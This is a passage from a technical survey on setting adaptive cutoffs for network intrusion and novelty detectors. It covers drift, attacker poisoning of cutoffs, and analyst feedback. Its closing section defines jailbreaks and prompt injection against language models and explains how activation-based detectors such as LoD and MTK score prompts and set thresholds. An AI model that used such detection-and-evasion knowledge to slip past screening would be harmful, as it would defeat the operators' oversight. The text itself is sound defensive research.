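This cutoff changes during use, unlike the per-class cutoffs that Xian and colleagues call dynamic. Someone still has to choose the window length. A thousand independent scores would set the rejection rate to within about 0.7 percentage points, but on the example network 1,000 flows pass in less than nine seconds, so a single backup job could fill the window. With a full day of scores, the cutoff is more stable but takes half a day to move halfway to its new value. It is also the same for the quiet night and the busy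 afternoon.

### Small steps after each flow

A detector can avoid storing scores by moving the cutoff slightly after every flow. Let $r_i$ be 1 if the detector rejects flow $i$ and 0 if it accepts it. With a target rejection rate $a$ and step size $\eta$, the update is

$$t_{i+1} = t_i + \eta\,(r_i - a).$$

With a 5% target and a step size of 0.01, a rejection raises the cutoff by 0.0095 and an acceptance lowers it by 0.0005. Nineteen acceptances cancel one rejection, so the cutoff settles where the detector rejects one flow in 20.

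Adding up the updates over $N$ flows gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i = a + \frac{t_{N+1} - t_1}{\eta N}.$$

If the cutoff moves from 1.645 to 2.145 over 10,000 flows with a step size of 0.01, the detector has rejected exactly 5.5% of them. This follows from arithmetic alone, with no assumption about the traffic. As long as the cutoff stays within a limited range, the average rejection rate gets closer to the target as the number of flows $N$ grows.

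Larger steps follow drift faster but make the cutoff less steady. For independent scores in the example, the approximate trade-off is:

| Step size | Flows needed to get halfway to the new cutoff | Standard deviation of the false alarm rate once settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 1.6 points |
| 0.01 | 500 | 0.5 points |
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 0.2 points |

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, apply the same idea to conformal prediction. They adjust the significance level instead of the cutoff itself:

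$$a_{i+1} = a_i + \eta\,(a - e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 if the true answer fell outside the prediction set and 0 otherwise. The cutoff is the $1-a_i$ percentile of earlier scores, which can include the most recent ones. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.005, one error lowers $a_i$ from 5% to 4.525%, which raises the cutoff and makes the next error less likely.

If the level falls to zero or below, the cutoff becomes infinite and no error can occur. At 1 or above, every case counts as an error. The level therefore stays between $-\eta$ and $1+\eta$, and starting from $a_1 = a$, the average error over $N$ cases differs from the target by at most

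$$\frac{\max(a,\,1-a) + \eta}{\eta N}.$$

With these settings, this is 1.9 percentage points after 10,000 cases. *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that the guarantee requires no assumptions about how the data is generated, so it holds under any drift.

However, the guarantee covers only the long-run average, so error rates of 0% at night and 10% by day would meet a 5% target if traffic were evenly divided between the two. Gibbs and Candès also bounded how closely the level follows its ideal value, but only when the size of the shift is known and the data follows a particular kind of model. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes those requirements, and its method adapts to shifts of changing size.

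The larger difficulty for attack detection is obtaining $e_i$, because a rejection can be identified as an error only if the flow is known to be benign. Without labels, the detector has to count every rejection as an error. The guarantee still holds, but for the rejection rate instead of the false alarm rate.

### Extrapolating from the highest scores

A sliding window needs far more than 10,000 scores to set a stable cutoff for a false alarm rate of 0.01%. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) instead estimates the shape of the upper tail of the score distribution and extends it beyond the scores seen so far.

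Their method, SPOT, begins with $n$ scores and a preliminary level $u$, such as the 98th percentile. It fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extremes, to the amounts by which the $N_u$ highest scores exceed $u$. If $\sigma$ is the fitted scale and $\xi$ the fitted shape, the cutoff for a target rate $a$ is

$$t = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{a\,n}{N_u}\right)^{-\xi} - 1\right].$$

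Suppose 10,000 benign scores have a 98th percentile of 2.054, with 200 scores above it, and the fit gives $\sigma = 0.404$ and $\xi = -0.1$. For a target of 0.01%, the cutoff is 3.72, which matches the exact value for a normal distribution.

SPOT raises an alarm when a new score is above $t$, and leaves that score out of the fit. It adds a score between $u$ and $t$ to the tail, refits the distribution and recalculates $t$. A lower score only increases $n$.

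SPOT follows drift slowly because it keeps its old tail scores. DSPOT, a variant for drifting data, first subtracts the average of recent scores that raised no alarm, then applies SPOT to the difference. This subtraction removes the drift in the example once the recent average has risen by 0.5, but it doesn't remove a change in the spread of scores.

### Controlling the share of false alarms

An analyst may care more about what share of alarms are false than about what share of benign flows trigger one. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that most methods control only the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms, so the actual share in a particular period can be higher.

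Shiraishi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Reliable Anomaly Detection via Neuromorphic Sensing and Communications*, control this rate with a significance level, $a_i$, that changes over time. For each period $i$, their detector calculates an e-value, a measure of evidence that should average at most 1 in normal conditions, and raises an alarm if it exceeds $1/a_i$. If that average is at most 1, the probability of an alarm in normal conditions is at most $a_i$.

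The level depends on when earlier alarms occurred:

$$a_i = q\left[b\,\max(w_i,\,1-\delta) + \sum_{j} \delta^{\,i-\rho_j}\, w_{i-\rho_j}\right]$$

The target false discovery rate is $q$, and $\rho_j$ is the period of the $j$-th alarm. The weights $w$ never increase and add up to 1, $\delta$ makes old alarms count for less, and $b$ is a constant. Each alarm raises the level for a while, so the next alarm needs less evidence. A rule that targets the rejection rate instead makes the next alarm harder to trigger.

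With a target of 10% and both $\delta$ and $b$ at 0.99, the level falls to about 0.1% after a long period without alarms, so an e-value has to exceed 1,010, compared with 10 at a fixed level of 10%.

Shiraishi and colleagues compared a fixed level with a changing one in simulations of a sensor that fires in 10% of time slots under normal conditions and more often during an anomaly. The fixed level missed the 10% target when anomalies were rare, because false alarms from the many normal periods outnumbered the few real detections. The changing level met the target throughout but detected fewer anomalies.

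The e-value does not satisfy its own condition, which is that it average at most 1 in normal conditions. It compares how well the normal firing rate explains a period with how well the best-fitting rate at or above normal explains it. The best-fitting rate comes from the same period, so the ratio is never below 1 and averages more than 1 in normal conditions (about 8 with 50 time slots). The target probably held because the cutoff is so cautious. After a long period without alarms, at least 15 of the 50 slots must contain a spike to trigger one, which has a probability of about 0.007% in normal conditions.

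The method also assumes a known normal firing rate. Drift in normal behaviour would invalidate the e-values, so the level adapts to how common anomalies are but not to changes in benign traffic. Adapting the level also cannot make a weak score useful. With one attack in 100,000 flows and the overlapping scores of the earlier example, a detector would have to raise almost no alarms to meet a 10% target.

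### What adaptive detectors gained

In principle, the best sequence of cutoffs performs at least as well as the best fixed cutoff, because a sequence can also stay constant. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* for the thresholds that decide when a model should adapt to drift. They call the dynamic strategy strictly superior, but the theorem allows a tie and does not show that a particular update rule will find the best sequence.

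Their own rule needs labels. After a drift alarm, it runs three models side by side, one for a late alarm, one for an on-time alarm and one for a false alarm. It then uses the labels to find the most accurate model, which determines the next threshold. On a dataset of airline flights, this reduced the number of drift alarms from 36 to three and raised accuracy from 48.6% to 58.3%.

*EcoDefender* (Jamshidi, Bellaïche and Abdul Wahab, 2025) presents a detector for small gateways that connect household and industrial devices to a network. An autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and reconstructs its input, is trained on benign flows and reconstructs unfamiliar ones poorly. An isolation forest measures how easily random splits separate a flow from the others. The detector combines the autoencoder's reconstruction error with the isolation forest's score and compares the result with a cutoff.

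The designers set the cutoff using labelled validation data. An optional online mode sets it without labels, using an alert-rate budget and percentiles from a sliding window.

The full system had an F1 score of 0.92 on the Bot-IoT dataset, compared with 0.88 for the autoencoder alone, 0.89 for the isolation forest alone and 0.90 for a plain combination. The final addition, adaptive weighting of the two models' scores, raised F1 from 0.91 to 0.92. None of these results compares the adaptive cutoff with a fixed one.

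Jamshidi and colleagues also report an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.20, which they attribute to class imbalance. This does not fit with their precision of 94% and recall of 91%, which imply an area of at least 0.75 on the same data. The 0.20 must therefore come from a test with a much smaller share of attacks.

**A cascade with adjustable class cutoffs.** Mchina, Mduma and Sinde (2026), in *Adaptive Decision-Level Intrusion Detection for Known and Zero-Day Attacks*, first check whether a flow matches a known attack type with enough confidence. They send flows classified as normal to a second detector, which combines four signs of novelty. Each known attack type $c$ has a minimum confidence $\theta_c$, and a lower minimum produces more alarms. The update is

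$$\theta_c \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(\theta_c - 0.01\,(0.90 - R_c),\; 0.05,\; 0.95\big),$$

where $R_c$ is the estimated recall over the latest 100 predictions and the clip keeps the result between 0.05 and 0.95. If recall is 70%, the minimum confidence falls by 0.002. An update takes 124 microseconds, while training the models takes about four minutes.

This design was compared with static cutoffs on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. With adaptive cutoffs, accuracy rose from 98.33% to 98.68%, and recall for password-guessing attacks rose from 66% to 80%. For web attacks, recall rose from 91% to 99%, but precision fell from 89% to 65%. Those rates are consistent with a test set of 139 web attacks, where the adaptive version found 11 more of them but wrongly labelled 60 more flows as web attacks.

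However, Mchina and colleagues used the true labels to calculate recall in this comparison and describe the result as an upper bound. In real use, the cascade would have to estimate recall from the classifier's confidence, which gives little information about attacks that it confidently labels normal. Barbero and colleagues' results also suggest that confidence becomes unreliable under drift. Mchina and colleagues' comparison contained no deliberate drift, because its training and test flows came from a random split instead of different periods. They leave long-term drift to future work.

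With two attack types withheld from training, the novelty detector caught 87% of attack flows at a false alarm rate of 0.19%. The complete cascade had a false alarm rate of 1.98%, which would mean 198,000 false alarms a day on the example network.

*IDSMorph* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) moves the definition of normal traffic instead of the cutoff. Its neural networks learn from unlabelled traffic and then stay fixed. During use, the system groups the flows to each service by similarity and takes the centre of the largest group as normal. It does the same across similar services and for the behaviour of client machines. A flow raises an alarm if it is too far from any of these centres.

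The system then uses a statistical test to check whether the recent centres follow a stable pattern. If they do, it smooths the new centre using the earlier ones. If not, it uses the new centre directly. The permitted distance from the centre stays fixed, but because the centre moves, the effect is similar to DSPOT's subtraction of a recent average.

Across 14 datasets, IDSMorph had an average AUC of 0.9994 with this history and 0.9900 without it, compared with 0.9356 for the best existing detector. Removing the dynamic boundaries lowered its F1 score by 21 points. This is the strongest evidence for adaptation among the three systems, although the test seems to have removed the separate boundaries for each service as well as their updating. Moving from one dataset to another lowered existing detectors' scores by 55 points on average but barely changed IDSMorph's.

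Fu and colleagues also ran the system for a month on a research organisation's network, where a separate team chose when and how to attack test machines. It caught every recorded attack with a precision of 99.99%. Less than 0.0005% of the network's 2.27 billion traffic records were malicious, so if the precision covers all of that traffic, the system raised about one false alarm in the month.

Fu and colleagues used the attack times and target addresses to evaluate the results, not to build the boundaries. The deployment included so little malicious traffic, however, that it is weak evidence of how the system would handle an attacker who kept sending traffic until that traffic came to look normal.

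### A steady alert rate can hide an attack

A rule that uses only scores can keep the share of rejected flows constant, but it cannot ensure that it rejects the right flows. Suppose attack flows make up 10% of a window and have the highest scores. A cutoff at the 95th percentile then rejects exactly 5% of the flows, all of them attacks, but accepts the other half of the attacks.

The same thing happens to a lesser extent when the scores overlap. The table compares a static cutoff with a 95th-percentile window that has had time to adjust. The attack's average score is 2 throughout.

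| Situation | Static: false alarms | Static: misses | Window: false alarms | Window: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack flows are rare, no drift | 5% | 36% | 5% | 36% |
| Attack flows are rare, benign mean rises by 0.5 | 12.6% | 36% | 5% | 56% |
| Attack fills 10% of traffic, no drift | 5% | 36% | 1.2% | 61% |

In the middle row, the window lowers the false alarm rate as intended, but the detector also catches fewer attacks. In the last row, the window makes the detector worse just when the attack is largest. The two cases initially give the update rule similar rejection rates, 12.6% and 10.9%.

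On a quiet day the rule has the opposite fault, because it still rejects 5% of flows even when all of them are benign. EcoDefender's alert-rate budget does this by design. A steady number of alerts can help an understaffed team plan its work, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the traffic is.

### Moving the cutoff on purpose

An attacker can poison an adaptive cutoff by sending traffic meant to change it. With a percentile window, high-scoring flows that are harmless in themselves are enough. If they make up 4% of the window, the cutoff rises from 1.645 to 2.31. Above 5%, the cutoff falls among the attacker's own scores.

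Updates after each flow are vulnerable too. With a step size of 0.01, it takes 143 consecutive rejections to raise the cutoff from 1.645 to 3, where the detector misses 84% of the example attack. The rejected flows trigger alarms, but analysts who investigate would find nothing harmful.

An attacker can avoid a sudden burst by changing the traffic gradually, so that each day looks much like the one before. In general, any reference built from unlabelled traffic is vulnerable to this, and the faster it adapts, the less traffic an attacker needs. IDSMorph assumes that benign behaviour forms the largest group. Comparing a service with similar services can expose a single corrupted group, but Fu and colleagues acknowledge that sustained poisoning remains a limitation.

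### Limits, trusted traffic and exclusions

One defence is to limit how far and how fast the cutoff can move. If it can rise by at most 0.1 a day, an attacker needs two weeks to push it from 1.645 to 3. A legitimate change of 0.5 takes five days, with extra false alarms in the meantime. Hard bounds, such as those used by Mchina and colleagues, also stop the cutoff from drifting without end. With such bounds, however, the long-run guarantee of adaptive conformal inference no longer holds, because it requires a level that can move freely. Once the cutoff reaches its bound, the rejection rate can stay off target indefinitely.

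Trusted reference traffic offers a more direct way to tell benign drift from an attack. The operator could run ordinary tasks, such as page loads, logins and backups, from machines under its control and score the resulting flows with the rest of the traffic. If the rejection rate rises to 12.6% for trusted flows too, benign traffic has probably drifted, and the operator should move the cutoff. If the trusted rate stays at 5% while the overall rate rises, the operator should leave the cutoff alone and investigate. An outside attacker cannot easily alter this reference, but scripted tasks will not cover everything that real users do, so a new application missing from the scripts would still look like an attack.

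The detector can also leave rejected inputs out of its updates, as SPOT does. This keeps conspicuous attacks from raising the cutoff, but it biases the reference toward familiar traffic. Suppose a detector rejects the top 5% of benign flows and sets its next cutoff at the 95th percentile of the flows it accepted. The new cutoff accepts only 95% of 95% of benign flows, so the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 9.75%. It rises to 14.3% and then 18.5% in the next two windows, and after ten windows it is 40%, even though the traffic has not changed. The rule that takes a small step after each flow would do no better, because without rejected flows its cutoff can only fall.

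SPOT largely avoids this spiral because it removes so few benign scores, about one in 10,000 at a target of 0.01%. But its cutoff can stay too low after a large change. If benign scores rose by 4, a cutoff of 3.72 would flag 61% of benign flows, and SPOT would not use their scores to update the cutoff. Rare legitimate activity, such as a monthly maintenance job, would also trigger an alarm every time, because its scores would never enter the reference.

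Learning from accepted inputs is risky because some were accepted by mistake. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updates its models using its own predictions as labels. The updates kept its performance steady for most of a two-year test, but it deteriorated in the last four months as wrong predictions became training labels and led to more wrong predictions. Breaking this loop requires labels from outside the detector for at least a sample of the traffic.

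## Using analysts' verdicts to move the cutoff and add classes

An analyst who investigates a rejected flow can usually tell whether it was harmless. An operator can use these verdicts to move the cutoff and turn groups of rejected flows into new known classes.

### What verdicts add

In the earlier drift example, a rejection rate of about 12.6% could mean either a harmless new video-calling tool or an attack that had grown to 13% of all flows. Analysts' verdicts on as few as 20 rejected flows, chosen at random, can distinguish the two. Nearly all 20 will be harmless if the new tool is the cause, but about 13 will belong to the attack if it is.

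Analysts' verdicts also identify which rejections were errors, information that the adaptive conformal rule of Gibbs and Candès lacked. The detector can now raise its cutoff only after rejecting benign flows, so a burst of real attack flows no longer pushes the cutoff up.

However, analysts also have to check some accepted flows to estimate the miss rate, because verdicts on rejected flows don't show how many attacks the detector accepted. If analysts confirm 64 attack flows among those rejected in a day, the detector may have missed none or thousands.

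### Estimating how many novel inputs get through

*Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) sets the cutoff from such checks. It limits the "false positive rate", where "positive" means a known input. In attack detection, this rate is the share of novel attacks that the detector labels benign or gives the wrong attack name. Limiting this combined share to 5% therefore also keeps the miss rate at or below 5%.

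The detector starts by rejecting everything. For each input, it then:

1. sends the input to an expert if its score is above the current cutoff
2. otherwise accepts it, but still sends it to an expert with a fixed probability $p$
3. uses all the labels so far to estimate what share of novel inputs each possible cutoff would accept
4. adds a safety margin to each estimate and moves to the highest cutoff that stays within the limit

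The third step needs a correction because experts see every rejected input but only some of the accepted ones. Suppose 100 novel inputs arrive and the detector accepts 10 of them. With $p = 20\%$, experts check two of those 10. A simple count gives two acceptances among 92 labelled novel inputs, or 2.2%. Counting each checked acceptance as $1/p = 5$ inputs gives the correct rate, 10 out of 100.

In general, let $w_i$ be 1 for a novel input that the detector rejected when it arrived and $1/p$ for one that it accepted and an expert then checked. The estimated share accepted at cutoff $t$ is

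$$\hat F(t) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \le t]}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

This version comes from *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025), which extends the method. Vishwakarma and colleagues instead divide by the number of novel inputs and prove that the result is unbiased. But an operator cannot know that number, because it includes accepted inputs that nobody checked. Dividing by the total weight avoids this problem.

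### The safety margin

An estimate from a few labels can be too low by chance. The detector also recalculates it after every input and tries many cutoffs, which gives it many opportunities to pick one that only looks safe. Vishwakarma and colleagues therefore derive a margin that covers all times and all candidate cutoffs at once:

$$\psi = \sqrt{\frac{3c}{N}\left[2\ln\ln\frac{3cN}{2} + \ln\frac{2L}{\delta}\right]}, \qquad c = 1 - \beta + \frac{\beta}{p^2}$$

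Here $N$ is the number of novel inputs, $L$ is the number of candidate cutoffs, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure, and $\beta$ is the share of novel inputs found by checking accepted inputs. Rare checks widen the margin because each attack they find gets more weight.

With this margin, the share of novel inputs accepted stays within the limit with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof assumes that the known and novel inputs each come from a fixed distribution, that extreme scores are rare, and that the experts' labels are correct.

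The proved margin is too wide to be practical. With 1,000 candidate cutoffs, $\delta = 0.2$ and a 5% limit, the detector would need about 16,600 novel inputs before it could accept anything. The experiments instead use a narrower margin of similar form, with constants chosen by simulating coin tosses, so the proved guarantee does not apply to the reported results. The simulation measured how often the margin failed at a given step, and the chance of at least one failure over a whole run is higher.

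In simulations with the narrower margin, experts had to label every input until the detector found its first usable cutoff:

| Share of inputs that are novel | Inputs before the first cutoff | Novel inputs among them |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 |
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 |

Every row has about 354 novel inputs, so the wait depends on how long it takes to collect them.

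Vishwakarma and colleagues also tested their method on image collections. On the benchmark they used, a fixed cutoff that accepts 95% of known images can also accept 60% to 96% of novel ones. Their method kept that share below 5% when the distributions were stable. Without a safety margin, the share exceeded that limit.

### When traffic changes

The method does not correct for benign drift. Its estimate uses only novel inputs, so when benign scores rise, the cutoff does not move, and false alarms increase while the miss rate holds steady. A percentile window raises the cutoff instead, which holds the false alarm rate steady but increases misses. With a single cutoff and the same scoring method, an operator can hold only one of the two rates steady.

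A change in the novel inputs matters more, because labels from old attacks then give the wrong estimate. Vishwakarma and colleagues tested this by replacing the novel inputs halfway through a stream of 100,000 inputs. The detector adapted faster when it used only the most recent novel inputs, but using few of them kept the safety margin wide, so it accepted fewer known inputs. The detector can also start again by rejecting everything once the estimate exceeds the limit by more than the margin.

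One of the windows held 5,000 novel inputs. The example network has 100 novel attack flows a day, so filling that window would take at least 50 days.

### Updating the score as well

ASAT (adaptive scoring, adaptive threshold) also uses the experts' labels to train a small neural network that computes a new score. The network takes features from the existing classifier and learns to accept many known inputs and few novel ones. ASAT then discards the cutoff from this training and sets a new one with the method above. In the main tests, it retrained after every 100 additional novel inputs at first and less often later.

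On images, ASAT kept its acceptance rate for novel inputs below 5%, and it eventually accepted more known images than the original score could with any cutoff that met the same limit. The improvement was over 40% in two tests that began with a widely used energy score. An ordinary two-class network trained on the same kind of feedback exceeded the 5% limit because its training did not enforce that limit.

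Yamada and colleagues also simulated a stream of 100,000 inputs, a fifth of them novel. With a 5% limit, ASAT needed 2,534 inputs to set its first cutoff and eventually accepted 87.4% of known inputs, close to the best possible 89.1%. With a 1% limit, it needed 66,004 inputs and accepted only 49.6%, compared with a best possible 71.1%. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so a limit five times stricter needs roughly 25 times as many labels.

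Raising the probability of checking an accepted input from 5% to 40% hardly affected accuracy but increased the number of labels from about 36,000 to 60,000. Experts therefore labelled at least a third of the stream. That workload might suit a hospital reading brain scans, the example in both papers, but not a busy network.

The guarantee for ASAT covers a more careful version than the one tested. The guaranteed version sets the cutoff for each new scoring function using only labels collected after that function was trained, and keeps the old function in use until it has enough of those labels. The tested version sets the cutoff using the same examples that trained the function. This is the same fault as setting a percentile from training scores, and it could let through a larger share of fresh novel inputs than estimated. In the tests, that share did not exceed 5% while the distributions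 were stable.

When the novel inputs changed, however, ASAT at first accepted more of them than the version with a fixed score, because it had specialised in the earlier ones. An attacker who changes methods could benefit from this weakness.

### The cost of checking accepted flows

The example network carries 10 million flows a day, of which 100 belong to a novel attack. Collecting 354 novel flows would take three and a half days, and analysts would have to label all 35 million flows from that period. At 45 minutes per flow, the labeling would take more than three million working days.

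If the operator skips this stage and checks 0.1% of accepted flows, that means about 10,000 checks a day, enough to occupy some 900 analysts. Even if the detector accepted all 100 attack flows each day, the checks would find only one every ten days on average. With the 5% false alarm cutoff from the earlier example, the detector misses 36 attack flows a day, and the checks find one about every four weeks.

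Each attack flow found this way counts as 1,000 in the estimate, so the estimate depends largely on luck. The table shows what the operator might conclude after 28 days, assuming that analysts also identify every attack flow among the roughly 500,000 flows rejected each day. The true miss rate is 36%.

| Attack flows found by the checks | Probability | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0% |
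| 1 | 37% | 36% |
| 2 | 19% | 53% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 63% or higher |

Even in the second row, where the estimate is right, the narrower safety margin would be 57 percentage points, which is too wide to meet any useful limit on misses.

Random checks are better at revealing large attacks. If an attack made up 1% of accepted flows, a day's checks would find about 100 examples. But if a day's checks find nothing, we can rule out only attacks with more than about 3,000 accepted flows, at 95% confidence.

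An operator can improve the chance of finding attacks by checking flows just below the cutoff more often and weighting them to account for the uneven checking. In the example, concentrating all the checks on scores between 1 and 1.645 would find about five times as many attack flows, but still only one every five or six days. It would also provide no information about attacks with lower scores.

Wrong verdicts can also distort the estimate. If analysts mistook 1% of harmless accepted flows for attacks, they would report about 95 false attacks a day from these checks and at most 0.1 real ones, so the estimate would mostly measure their mistakes. An error rate of 1% is optimistic, given how often the analysts in Moosmann and colleagues' test misjudged alarms. Yamada and colleagues leave noisy labels to future work.

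When attacks are rare, the operator can use analysts' verdicts to keep the false alarm rate on target, but not to show that the miss rate is low. To measure misses, the operator could instead run known attack tools against its own machines and count how many of the resulting flows the detector accepts, although the result would apply only to those attacks.

### Learning from confirmed false alarms

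Some systems use only the verdicts that analysts already produce. *IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that learns rules for benign traffic to each server. A rule is a set of ranges, such as a mean packet length between 120 and 860 bytes, and the detector flags any flow that matches no rule. It has no single numerical cutoff to move, so it adapts by adding rules.

Operators confirm false alarms during their normal work. When the false alarm rate on verified traffic passes 1%, the system generates artificial benign flows from its existing rules, retrains on these and the confirmed false alarms, and adds the resulting rules to the old ones. It does not need to store the original traffic.

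The meaning of that 1% depends on which flows the operators verify. If they investigate only alarms, most verified flows will be harmless and the trigger will fire almost constantly. If the 1% refers to all benign flows, the example network would have to produce 100,000 false alarms a day to trigger an update.

Fu and colleagues prove that an update never rejects a flow that the system previously accepted. This protects legitimate traffic, but automatic updates can only expand what the system treats as benign. If an analyst approves an attack by mistake, similar attacks will pass until someone edits or removes the rule. The system relies on trustworthy verdicts, and Fu and colleagues leave protection against manipulated ones to future work.

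In a test on the five days of CICIDS2017, IDSForge improved its F1 score from 97.55% after learning from Monday's benign traffic to 99.65% after all five days. The average normalised volume of its rules grew from 0.12 to 0.68 over the same period. The system updated at the end of each day using that day's benign training flows, so the test did not use the 1% trigger or realistic analyst feedback. At the end, it still flagged 0.34% of benign flows, which would be 34,000 false alarms a day on the example network.

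### Turning rejected flows into new classes

Verdicts can also give new attacks a name. When an attack recurs, labelling its flows "suspicious" each time wastes work, because analysts have to identify it again. The usual remedy is to:

1. collect the rejected flows and group similar ones
2. have an analyst investigate a few flows from each group and name it
3. add the named groups to the classifier as known classes
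4. set the cutoffs again

OCN, the neural network in the earlier comparison of open-set detectors, suits this procedure because it assigns each flow to the class with the nearest average. Its developers group the rejected flows by the features the network has learned, then add the centre of each new group to the list of class averages, so the classifier can learn a class without full retraining. Grouping does not show whether the flows are malicious, so an analyst still has to decide whether a group is a new attack or something harmless, such as the monthly maintenance job.

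Souza and colleagues describe an earlier system by Yao and colleagues that relies more on people. A specialist labels a small subset of the rejected flows, and a decision tree trained on those labels classifies the rest. The cascade in *MI²DAS* also keeps a pool of unknown attacks for updating its models.

Grouping rejected flows can save analysts a lot of work. If 1,000 flows form five groups, an analyst who investigates ten from each needs 50 investigations instead of 1,000. But this depends on each group containing only one kind of traffic. If a group contains 900 harmless backups and 100 transfers of stolen files, a random sample of ten will contain only backups about a third of the time, and the analyst will then approve the thefts along with the backups.

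Barrett and colleagues note that retraining on poor labels can pass on the labels' biases, although their detector can reject drifting flows whatever the quality of the labels. They suggest that people or language models could propose names and groups for rejected traffic, but have not tested this. *Network Intrusion Detection Adaptability under Spurious Labels* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which a system has only a few examples of each new class and some labels are wrong. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the system's F1 scores for new classes ranged from 84% to 93%, depending on the classifier, its pre-training and the choice of stored examples.

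### How a new class changes the other cutoffs

Adding a class can change the labels of flows that have nothing to do with it. This can happen in the multi-class Energy-based Flow Classifier, which checks only the cutoff of the lowest-energy class. Suppose an operator adds a "data theft" class with a cutoff of −55 to the earlier example, where the benign cutoff is −40:

| Flow | Benign energy | Data-theft energy | Label before | Label after |
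|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −48 | −52 | Benign | Suspicious |
| B | −35 | −60 | Suspicious | Data theft |

Flow B now gets a label from the new class, as intended. But flow A now has its lowest energy under the data-theft model and fails that model's cutoff, although neither its benign energy nor the benign cutoff has changed. If A is an ordinary page load, the new class has created a false alarm.

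A confidence cutoff can have the same problem. Suppose a classifier accepts labels above 80% confidence and is 85% confident that a flow is benign. If the new class increases the softmax denominator by a tenth, the confidence falls to 77% and the classifier rejects the flow. If a detector instead rejects only flows outside every class's cutoff, adding a class cannot cause new rejections, but the detector may mislabel the next novel attack instead of rejecting it.

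The operator therefore has to recalibrate the whole classifier on fresh flows from every class, including the new one. At first, the new class may have too few flows to set its own cutoff.

Adding a class also removes labels that a human-feedback cutoff depends on. Suppose experts have found 400 novel flows, enough for a 5% limit, and the operator then adds a known class for an attack that accounts for 300 of them. Only 100 novel flows remain, and the narrower safety margin grows to almost 9 percentage points. This exceeds the 5% limit, so no cutoff can meet it and the method goes back to sending every flow to an expert.

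## Screening prompts for unfamiliar attacks on language models

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model produce content that its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text meant to override the instructions the model should follow. It can appear in a user's message or in a web page or email that the model reads.

Operators can screen for both as they do for network traffic, by blocking or reviewing any input that scores above a cutoff. Safe prompts are plentiful and nobody knows what the next attack will look like, so designers often set the cutoff using safe prompts alone.

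### Scoring a prompt

A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each producing a long list of numbers called activations. Activations can differ between harmful and harmless requests even when an attacker disguises the wording. A detector can use them as features, much as an intrusion detector uses packet counts, but only if the operator has access to the model's internals.

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, introduced a detector called Learning to Detect (LoD) for models that accept both text and images. They tested it with different safe data in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025). LoD builds its score in four steps:

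1. At each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability that the input is unsafe. These classifiers train on 100 pairs of safe and openly harmful inputs, with no jailbreaks among them.
2. LoD keeps the layers whose classifiers are at least 90% accurate on other inputs of the same kind.
3. An autoencoder, trained on 320 safe inputs, reconstructs the list of probabilities.
4. The score is the reconstruction error, $s(x) = \lVert \hat{p}(x) - p(x) \rVert^2$, where $p(x)$ is the original list and $\hat{p}(x)$ the reconstruction.

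In an invented example with three layers, a jailbreak produces probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5. The autoencoder has learned only safe patterns and reconstructs them as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives a score of 0.42. A safe prompt with probabilities near 0.1 at every layer would score close to zero.

Text-only detectors work similarly. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) presents MTK, which ranks 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts by their closeness to a new prompt at each layer. It then averages the ranks of the nearest benign prompts. The average is 2 if the three nearest benign prompts rank first, second and third, and 4 if two malicious prompts rank ahead of them. An isolation forest trained on benign prompts scores how unusual the sequence of averages is, and the cutoff is a percentile of benign scores. FrameShield,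 described in *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), scores how unusually a prompt presents its request and uses a 95th-percentile cutoff.

### A cutoff from 100 or 200 safe prompts

Liang and colleagues set LoD's cutoff at the 90th percentile of scores for safe questions about images, so it should flag about 10% of similar safe prompts. Because of sampling error, the actual rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points with 100 questions and 2 points with 200.

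The first study used about 200 questions from a collection called MOAT and took its safe test questions from another collection, SEED-Bench. The second used about 100 questions from MM-Vet2 and took its safe test questions from the same collection. The F1 scores are averages over five types of jailbreak in the first study and six in the second.

| Model | Cutoff from MOAT | F1, SEED-Bench test | Cutoff from MM-Vet2 | F1, MM-Vet2 test |
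|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.075 | 0.988 | 0.253 | 0.949 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.071 | 0.985 | 0.335 | 0.947 |
| CogVLM | 0.041 | 0.995 | 0.207 | 0.921 |

A detector that caught every attack and flagged 10% of the safe inputs would have an F1 score of 0.952 on a set of 400 safe and 400 attacked inputs. The MM-Vet2 results for LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL are almost that high.

The SEED-Bench results are higher because its questions score lower than MOAT questions, so the detector flagged fewer safe questions than intended. Every attack scored above the cutoff, so the F1 scores imply false alarm rates of only 1% to 3%. MM-Vet2 questions score much higher. They average 0.107 on LLaVA, above the MOAT cutoff of 0.075, so that cutoff would have flagged far more than 10% of them.

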